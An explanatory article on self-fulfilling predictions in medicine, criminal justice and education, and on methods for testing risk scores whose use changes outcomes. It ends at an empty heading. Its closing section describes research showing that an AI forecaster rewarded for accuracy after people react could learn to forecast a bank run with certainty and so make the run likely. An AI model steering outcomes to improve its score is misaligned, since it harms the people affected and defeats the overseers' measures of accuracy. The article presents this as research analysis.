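The main study of patient outcomes followed 590,736 people at five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review. It focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. The study compared patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group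 with prompt confirmation.

Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the comparison was not randomised. Suppose that quick confirmation made no difference, and that 10% of 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis die, as do 20% of 1,000 with confusing symptoms. If clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, 13.3% of the quickly confirmed patients will die, compared with 17.5% of the others, and the alert will seem to save lives even though it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for things a doctor notices at the bedside that aren't recorded. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

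The study also compared fast responses with slow ones, and every patient in it had an alert, so it can't show how many would have received antibiotics just as soon without TREWS.

A trial in five Saudi hospitals came closer to answering that question. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, a computer calculated sepsis alerts for patients on 45 wards, but staff could not see them at first. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. But the alerts used a short clinical checklist, not machine learning, so the trial is stronger evidence for sepsis alerts in general than for AI.

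Trials of more complex alerts have mostly shown faster treatment. In a randomised trial in a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes. In an American trial with 598 emergency patients, an early warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The median time patients spent alive and out of hospital during the first 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. Because the two measures were tested together, it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the warning and how much from the pharmacist.

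The evidence on deaths is mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review published in October 2026, covers two trials of sepsis monitoring. One found shorter hospital stays and fewer deaths, while the other found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured. TREWS probably helps some patients, but the estimate of 3.3 percentage points is uncertain.

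An alert does nothing if staff ignore it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. This widely used model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms. It also relied on signs that doctors were already worried. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. An alert can't speed up treatment if it arrives when the doctor already suspects sepsis. TREWS may have done better partly because nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design it, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

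### Forecasts that lead doctors to end treatment

Doctors often have to forecast whether a patient in a coma will recover, using reflexes, brain scans, recordings of brain activity and blood tests. If the forecast is bad, they may advise the family to end life support. *Burying our mistakes* reports that doctors tend to limit treatment when they think survival is unlikely, for instance when they put the chance below 10%. It also reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

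*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if doctors end treatment because of a wrong forecast, the patient dies anyway and nobody finds out. The death can also make later forecasts more pessimistic. In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien simulated patients with brain injuries, 27.5% of whom would have regained at least partial independence within six months. In one scenario, doctors ended treatment for a quarter of the patients at random. Researchers who counted all those deaths as unavoidable would have put the recovery rate at 20.7%. But if doctors ended treatment only for patients who would have done badly, the same method gave the right rate. The harm therefore depends on how often doctors end treatment for patients who could have recovered.

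In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 patients who had died in hospital after a cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Doctors had ended life support for 867 of the patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had limited their treatment.

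| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 64% of cases | 16% of cases |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The paper's main finding is that 64% of these patients had some chance of recovery, but one expert's estimate of a 1% chance was enough to include a patient in that 64%. The typical estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them too pessimistic.

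A more direct method is to follow patients whose doctors continued treatment. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. A year later, 33 of them had recovered well. A single bad sign could be misleading, since 5 of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and later recovered well had no reflexes in their pupils or corneas. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days recovered well.

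This is reassuring about careful forecasts, though the numbers are small. Even if two bad signs wrongly ruled out recovery for 9% of patients who could recover, a group of 33 such patients would include no errors about one time in 20. The study also left out patients whose doctors had ended treatment in the first four weeks. These patients' test results looked at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly, so most would probably not have recovered. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also found no unexpected late recoveries among patients whom doctors had kept alive despite a poor forecast.

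Forecasts seem less reliable after head injuries. An American study compared intensive-care patients whose treatment ended early with similar patients whose treatment continued. It concluded that some of those who died might have survived, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024). The study covered 1,392 patients at 18 hospitals, but only 90 had died after treatment was withdrawn. These 90 were on average 17 years older than the others and had worse injuries, so close matches were hard to find.

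UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study in which more than a third of patients who were fully dependent on others three months after a head injury were at least partly independent within two years. Patients who recover well often don't follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, but doctors often end treatment within three days. Some patients with a high risk on IMPACT, a common prognostic score, also became independent. The score can still be accurate, since one in five patients with an 80% risk should avoid the bad outcome, but there is a danger that doctors and families will treat that risk as a certainty.

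Doctors can override these forecasts, but they can also act on them too early. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, notes that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury before deciding to end treatment. In Elmer and colleagues' study, a quarter of the withdrawals among patients with poor neurological forecasts came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest.

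These studies measured harm from human forecasts, and harm from AI forecasts is still an inference. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses using machine learning to help doctors decide when further treatment is pointless, but acknowledges that research has never established a threshold for this. If doctors respond to a model's forecast as they do to their own, the model's mistakes will also be fatal and hard to detect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that such a model could still do well in accuracy tests.

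### Scores for reoffending

Some American courts use tools such as COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that these scores can be self-fulfilling. A high score makes a prison sentence more likely, and prison then makes later crime more likely, for example by separating people from their families, making it harder to find work, or exposing them to other offenders.

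Khosrowi and van Basshuysen illustrate the first step with the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. A report to the court gave his COMPAS risk scores but warned against using them to decide on probation or the length of his sentence. The judge still cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. When Loomis objected, the court replied that it would have given him the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen find this unconvincing because the court did not say what it would have done if the scores had been low. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as one factor among many.

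For the second step, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that linked prison to more reoffending by comparing people sent to prison with similar offenders who received suspended sentences or community service. They also cite studies that found similar effects from shorter detention before trial. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) compared people detained on minor charges in Harris County, Texas, with similar people who were released. Over the next 18 months, the detained group faced about 30% more new charges for serious crimes. But the two groups may have differed in ways that the court records did not show.

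*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) addresses this problem by comparing similar defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned more or less at random to strict or lenient bail judges. Detention prevented some crime before trial but increased it afterwards, with no clear effect overall. Release made defendants about 9 percentage points more likely to have a formal job three to four years later.

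How detention affects a score's accuracy therefore depends on the period the score covers. People in jail can't commit crimes outside it, so detention makes a forecast of reoffending less likely to come true at first and more likely later. The evidence that detention harms employment is stronger than the evidence that it increases crime overall. Neither study measured the effect of a risk score, so the claim that COMPAS causes crime is an inference from the two steps, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer their argument only as a proof of concept.

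Earlier sentencing decisions can also affect the data used to build a new score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine judges who wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend than women. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of each group would reoffend without prison and 40% after it. If judges jail 60% of the men and 20% of the women, then 36% of the men and 32% of the women reoffend. A developer who used these records would conclude that men were riskier, although the judges' decisions caused the entire difference. Judges' hunches can therefore be self-fulfilling too. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not oppose risk scores in principle, because researchers can at least study the effects of a written score.

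Judges often override the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to a risk tool but were more lenient with young defendants than it recommended. The tool did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. Simulations suggested that following it strictly would have reduced imprisonment somewhat overall but sent many more young people to prison.

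### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and race. It labelled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new students to look at first.

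*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the state's system for predicting which students would graduate on time ranked them well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. If the high-risk label brought students effective help, more of them should have graduated on time than the system predicted.

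To test this, they compared students just above and below the threshold. The state labelled students high risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of error of usually about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. With a 3-point margin, a student with a score of 75.4% was labelled high risk, while one with 75.6% was labelled moderate risk. Such students are almost identical, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label.

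Among 1,888 students close to the threshold, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -2 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from -2.7 to 7.1. These results are compatible with either no effect or a large one. A gain of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

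Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have also found little effect. In a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools with a warning system had slightly fewer frequently absent students after a year, but no fewer students with suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

One likely reason is that the Wisconsin label was not tied to a specific kind of help. The state recommended but did not require that schools act on high-risk students first, and about a third of districts did not regularly use the system. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should respond or systematically record what they did. Counsellors have no treatment for dropout risk equivalent to the antibiotics a doctor can prescribe for confirmed sepsis.

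The scores were also far too pessimistic, and more so for White students. White students with a score of about 35% and non-White students with a score of about 60% both graduated roughly 80% of the time. The estimated effect of the label is much too small for successful help to explain why students graduated so much more often than predicted. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would have helped White students before non-White students with the same actual risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

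Some students told The Markup, a news outlet, that they found the labels stigmatising (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*). Stigma could make a student give up on school, and so make the prediction come true. But the comparison at the threshold shows no sign that the label lowered graduation rates, and makes a reduction of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely.

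Perdomo and colleagues think the state did not need individual scores to decide where to send help. Within a school, facts about individual students added little to predictions based on the school and its district, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Extra money for those schools would reach many of the same students without labelling any of them.

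## How can a score be tested when acting on it changes the outcome?

Developers usually test a risk score by comparing it with what later happened to the people they scored, looking mainly at calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if predicted and observed frequencies agree. If the score predicts death, for example, about 20% of patients with a score of 20% should die. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who die above those who survive. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives about 0.5.

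Good ranking and calibration don't always go together. Wisconsin's dropout scores ranked students well but greatly overstated their risk of dropping out. If a hospital where 35% of patients die gave every patient a score of 35%, the scores would be calibrated, but their AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

Neither property shows whether using a score did any good, because both compare the score with outcomes that its use may have changed.

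### Twenty more deaths and a better AUC

Suppose a model gives 100 hospital patients a 20% risk of death and another 100 a 50% risk. Doctors treat everyone, and the predictions turn out to be exactly right, so 20 low-risk patients and 50 high-risk patients die. There are 70 × 130 = 9,100 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died had the higher score in 50 × 80 = 4,000 of these pairs, and the scores were tied in 20 × 80 + 50 × 50 = 4,100. The AUC counts each tie as half, so it is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or 0.66.

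The hospital then starts showing the scores to doctors, who decide that treating high-risk patients is pointless and stop doing it. Among the next 200 patients, the death rate in the high-risk group rises to 70%. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.75 because the gap between the two groups' death rates is now wider.

A calibration check would show a change, because the model predicted that 50% of these patients would die and 70% did. But developers often respond to poor calibration by refitting the model to recent data. The refitted model would give these patients a 70% risk, so it would be calibrated again, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

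Now suppose the hospital instead used the score to send an alert, and faster treatment cut the death rate in the high-risk group to 20%. Thirty lives would be saved, and the AUC would fall to 0.5, the same as a coin toss. If the alert cut the rate to 10%, the AUC would fall below 0.5.

| What doctors do | Deaths, low-risk group | Deaths, high-risk group | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone as before | 20 | 50 | 0.66 |
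| Stop treating the high-risk group | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |
| Respond to an alert | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Respond to a more effective alert | 20 | 10 | 0.40 |

A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep the use that caused 20 deaths and abandon the one that prevented 30. Refitting the model after the successful alerts would give everyone a risk of 20%, so the alerts would stop and the death rate in the high-risk group would return to 50%.

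### When a rising AUC means harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) work out when this can happen. In their simple setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the model is introduced, doctors give a treatment to everyone or to no one. Afterwards, they give it only to patients whose scores fall on one side of a threshold. This changes treatment for only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from that group.

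| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Low-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |

In the top row, for example, the high-risk patients lose their treatment. A higher AUC then means that the gap between the groups has widened, and since nothing has changed for the low-risk patients, the high-risk patients must be doing worse. The hospital that stopped treating high-risk patients belongs in this row, and the alert belongs in the bottom one.

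Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start to act on it. They prove that this always happens when a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects, and that the AUC always falls when doctors give a helpful treatment to high-risk patients instead. These results hold whatever the model's initial AUC, so a high AUC on historical data doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling model. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

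Their medical example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with incurable cancer. A hospital wants to spare people unnecessary side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped most. Those patients now die even sooner, which fits the model's predictions better and raises its AUC.

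A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment may look reliable because it has had no effect on outcomes. If half of high-risk patients died before a hospital used the model, and half of such patients still died afterwards, then either doctors treated them as before or the change in treatment made no difference.

In this setting, patients with the same score are alike, but real patients differ, so the good and bad effects of a change in treatment can cancel out. If the change saves ten high-risk patients and kills ten others with the same score, their death rate is still 50% and the model still looks calibrated. Stable calibration shows only that the overall death rate among patients with a given score did not change.

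The table also assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, which is rarely true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to look for harm from models already in use, but not to test new ones. They note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which cannot rule out this kind of harm.

### Randomising who sees the score

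To learn what a score does, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people without it. The death rate from the year before is a poor substitute, because a new drug or a milder flu season could have changed it. Randomisation gives a better comparison:

1. Run the model silently, so that researchers can check its predictions before anyone acts on them.
2. Choose at random which wards or clinics will see the scores.
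3. Compare outcomes for all eligible patients in both sets of wards, including those whose doctors ignored the score.

A trial of an opioid overdose risk score follows this pattern. According to *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the researchers ran the model in the background for four months before the trial and then planned to randomise primary care practices in and around Pennsylvania. The model recalculates patients' scores every week and classifies a patient as high risk if the score reaches a level that 7.5% of the original patients exceeded.

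Researchers often randomise whole wards instead of individual patients, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may also change how they treat similar patients whose scores they don't see. Randomising by ward requires more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 50% to 40%, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 385 in each arm. A trial that randomises wards of 50 patients needs about 760 in each arm, even if outcomes within a ward are only slightly similar (a correlation of 0.02).

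The main assumption is that what happens in one ward does not affect the others. If alerts draw nurses away from wards that don't have alerts, those wards will do worse and the alerts will look more effective than they are.

A trial of this kind measures the effect of a score as people actually use it, and they may use it very little. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* describes a trial with 76 kidney transplant patients whose new kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, doctors could see an AI estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year. The trial tested whether this led to more conversations about what to do if the kidney failed. In the AI group, 39% of patients reported such a conversation, compared with 40% in the other group. Feedback suggested that doctors made little use of the tool. With so few patients, the trial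 also couldn't rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

People may learn from a score without acting on it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of hypothetical patients. Seeing a machine-learning estimate made the clinicians' survival forecasts more accurate, but did not change whether they would refer patients to palliative care or start planning for the end of life.

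Researchers can instead randomise the action by giving a treatment to half of the patients with a given score. This shows whether the treatment works at that level of risk, and repeating it at other levels helps show where to set the threshold. But it does not show whether doctors will use the score. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts. Suppose staff act on that share of alerts, and treatment cuts a group's death rate from 50% to 20%. If the patients they treat are typical of the group, showing the alerts will cut its death rate by only about 4 percentage points. Randomising treatment is also unethical if doctors already know which option is better.

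Both kinds of trial need a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the action. *Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment in child protection in which workers could see an algorithm's risk scores for some reports of possible harm but not for others. Investigators rate a child's risk after a home visit, but only if the workers decide to investigate, so a tool that changed who got a visit would also change which children were rated. The experiment used hospital records, which don't depend on that decision, to compare harm to children with and without the tool at each level of predicted risk.

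Researchers also need to decide what they are comparing. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps: whether the doctor considers the score, what the doctor decides, and whether the patient gets the intended treatment. It compares care without a model with four ways of using one, in which doctors either follow every recommendation or use their judgement, and patients either always get the intended treatment or sometimes do not.

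The share of recommendations that doctors follow does not fully describe how they use a model. Suppose they reject 20 of 100 recommendations to treat, and treatment would save 30% of the sickest patients and 10% of the others. If the 20 untreated patients are among the sickest, six die who would have been saved, compared with two if they are among the others. Doctors followed 80% of recommendations in both cases. Yang and colleagues also point out that a doctor whose decision matches the recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

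### Randomising the prediction itself

Ordinary records may not show whether a score affects the outcome it predicts, because a model gives the same score to everyone with the same characteristics, and nobody sees how those people would have done with a different one. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that the effect of the score is then generally impossible to separate from the effect of the characteristics behind it. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding some randomness to the scores, or by using scores that come in steps and comparing people just either side of a step, who are otherwise alike. Both methods require a record of the score each person received, which many data sets leave out.

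Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a more drastic test before anyone deploys a model. Researchers assign predictions of "yes" or "no" at random, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two groups. The experiments that told teachers that randomly chosen students had unusual promise worked in the same way. If the outcome rates in the two groups are *a* and *b*, the estimated number of cases needed in each is:

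*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

The number 3.84 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The formula gives the number of cases at which a typical result just reaches significance, so a test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many cases.

| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
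| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 70% | 46 | 90 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl could not find a data set collected to test whether predictions change outcomes, so they used records from a Japanese online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a tiny effect on clicks in the menswear data, but their test detected it only 52% of the time, even with samples of 100,000. If a lender's predictions had an effect this small, an ordinary pilot study would miss it.

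The test compares averages, so it can also miss an effect that helps some people and hurts others. It is also often unacceptable, since no hospital, for example, could tell doctors that randomly chosen patients were beyond saving. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that it may be wrong to deploy a model when the effect may be too small for the test to detect, more testing would be too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effect.

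### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A threshold can provide a comparison without an experiment, as it did for Wisconsin's dropout labels. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot the outcome against the score, fit a line or curve on each side of the threshold, and measure the jump between them. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a scan for blood clots in the lungs affects the kidneys, since the scan involves injecting a contrast dye. Patients who get the scan may be sicker than those who don't, but doctors decide whether to order it partly based on whether a blood test result exceeds a threshold, and patients just above and just below that threshold should be very similar.

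If crossing the threshold makes treatment more likely but not certain, researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the treatment rate. Suppose 20% of patients just below the threshold and 50% of those just above it get a treatment, and the death rate is 3 percentage points lower just above the threshold. The treatment then reduces the risk of death by about 3 / 0.3 = 10 percentage points among patients who got it because they crossed the threshold. This assumes that crossing the threshold affects deaths only through the treatment.

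The method also requires that nobody adjusts scores to move them across the threshold. If nurses round up readings to trigger alerts for patients who look ill, patients just above the threshold will be sicker than those just below. This is a serious problem for credit ratings. Agencies know what a cut from BBB- to BB+ can trigger, and some evidence suggests that they hesitate to make costly downgrades. The companies they leave at BBB- may therefore differ from those they cut to BB+ in ways researchers can't observe.

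Scores that staff update repeatedly create another problem, which *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines for hospital alerts. Researchers may be tempted to use each patient's highest score during the stay, since it shows whether the patient ever crossed the threshold. But treatment after an alert can stop the score from rising further. In an invented example, a hospital sends alerts at a score of 7:

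| Highest score without alerts | Patients | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100 | 5 |
| 7 | 100 | 6 |
| 9 | 100 | 20 |

Suppose the treatment keeps half of the patients in the bottom row from going above 7, but prevents no deaths. There are now 150 patients with a highest score of 7, of whom 16 die, so their death rate is 10.7%. The rate just below the threshold is still 5%, so the alert seems to have caused deaths, although it had no effect on them. Researchers can avoid this error by using a score from before any alert, such as the one at admission. But some patients below the threshold at that point will cross it later, which makes the effect harder to detect.

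A threshold comparison also applies only to people near the threshold. If doctors consider ending treatment when a patient's chance of survival is below 10%, the comparison may show how this affects patients with a chance of about 10%, but not those with a chance of 2%.

### Monitoring people whom nobody treated

Hospitals want to know whether a model is still accurate after they deploy it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose each of 100 patients has a 50% risk of returning without a follow-up appointment and a 30% risk with one. If doctors schedule appointments for 80 of them, about 34 will return. A model that predicted 50% for each patient would seem to exaggerate the risk, even though it correctly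 predicted the risk without an appointment.

An obvious solution, checking the model only on patients who did not get an appointment, can raise false alarms, according to Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Suppose the hospital also has 100 patients with a 20% risk and gives none of them an appointment. Together with the 20 remaining high-risk patients, they make a group of 120, and 25% of them return. If doctors come to trust the model more and schedule appointments for 95 of the high-risk patients, only 21% of the untreated patients will return, even though neither the patients nor the model has changed.

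Monitoring patients with similar risks separately solves this problem. Half of the untreated high-risk patients return in both periods, so there is no false alarm. This works if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same outcomes without treatment. If doctors choose the sickest patients for appointments, those left untreated might return only 35% of the time. But Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still work if this bias stays constant. A rise from 35% to 50% would then be a warning sign, even though 35% underestimated the group's risk.

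If a rule requires action in every case above the threshold, no untreated high-risk cases are left to monitor. A hospital would then have to randomly assign some high-risk patients to go without an appointment.

Some errors are harder to fix. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a high risk score might make doctors more likely to readmit an emergency patient. The score would then affect whether a return visit counted as a readmission, and the model would seem more accurate than it was.

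Retraining adds another source of error, because mistakes in one version of a model affect the data used to train the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* finds that ordinary margins of error can then be much too small. For the lender whose default rate is *R(p) = 0.06 + 0.6p*, a score that is 1 percentage point too high makes the next round's default rate 0.6 points too high, on top of any new sampling error. After many rounds, the typical error is 25% larger than the sampling error in one round. If the lender calculates its 95% interval from the latest round's sampling error alone, the interval will contain the stable score of 15% only about 88% of the time.

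### Predicting the result of each action

Most risk models estimate what will happen under current care, meaning the mix of treatments that similar patients received in the past. Doctors who use such a model to choose a treatment may change that mix, which can make the estimates wrong. Prediction under intervention avoids this problem by estimating a separate risk for each action doctors could take. For the high-risk group in the opening example, it would give a 50% risk of death with treatment and 70% without, so doctors could see that the treatment helps. The estimates would also stay correct when doctors changed whom they treated, as long as the treatment worked as before.

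van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, collect examples of what can go wrong with ordinary models. One model estimated that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of death, which seemed to suggest that they could be treated at home. Their risk was probably low because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who needs statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), has a similar weakness. Some of the people in its data started taking statins later, so a low score does not necessarily mean a low risk without them.

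Adding the treatment to the model as another input is not enough. A New Zealand model called PREDICT gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine a 15% risk of heart disease or stroke within five years. Changing the entry for medicine to "no" reduces the estimate to 11%. This does not mean that she should stop taking the medicine, because people who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

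Mistakes like this can affect public policy. A study of deaths from Covid-19 in the United Kingdom seemed to show a lower risk for smokers, partly because its model included lung diseases that smoking causes. The study warned against reading its results as cause and effect, but policymakers did so, and France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people.

To predict the result of each treatment, developers start from the moment doctors choose a treatment and use only what doctors know by then. They gather data on patients who received each treatment and on the reasons for the choice, then adjust statistically for those reasons. The predictions are valid only if the data include every important factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Each kind of patient must also have sometimes received each treatment. If doctors always gave a drug to people with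 kidney disease, the data cannot show what would happen to those patients without it.

Developers often lack suitable data. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide who should start it. In randomised trials, doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment don't determine who gets it, but many trials are small and exclude the kinds of patients doctors usually see.

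A model that correctly predicts the result of each action may still do no good if doctors ignore or misunderstand it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore think the best way to test these models, too, is to randomise who has access to them.

### Rewarding accuracy

People often reward forecasters for accuracy, and developers train models to reduce error. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. With this measure, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance and cannot influence it expects to score best by forecasting 30%. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

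It can fail if the forecast affects the event. If *p* is the forecast and *R(p)* is the chance of the event after people react to it, the average squared error is:

[*p* − *R(p)*]² + *R(p)*[1 − *R(p)*]

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is smallest when the event is almost certain or almost impossible. A forecaster who can influence the event can therefore reduce the error by making the event easier to predict.

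In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a run with probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes *R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)*. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all exactly right, because each produces a chance of a run equal to the forecast.

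| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% gives the lowest error, but it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. A forecast of 10% would have matched the resulting chance of a run and been far better for the bank, but it would have had a higher error. Training that rewards the AI for low error after readers have reacted could teach it to forecast 100%.

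Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. With only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react, some rules can make the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as desired. But these rules are impractical because the reward for accuracy must be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. They also favour either the highest or the lowest correct forecast, which in the bank example could mean a 90% chance of a run. With three or more outcomes, even this partial solution is impossible. In simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

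An alternative is to train the forecaster to fit outcomes that have already occurred, without rewarding it for influencing future ones. This leads to a performatively stable forecast, which is correct once people have acted on it. As in the refinancing example, the forecast it reaches depends on the starting point. For the bank, repeated updating from 50% leads to 10%, while starting at 70% leads to 90%.

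### What conditional forecasts solve

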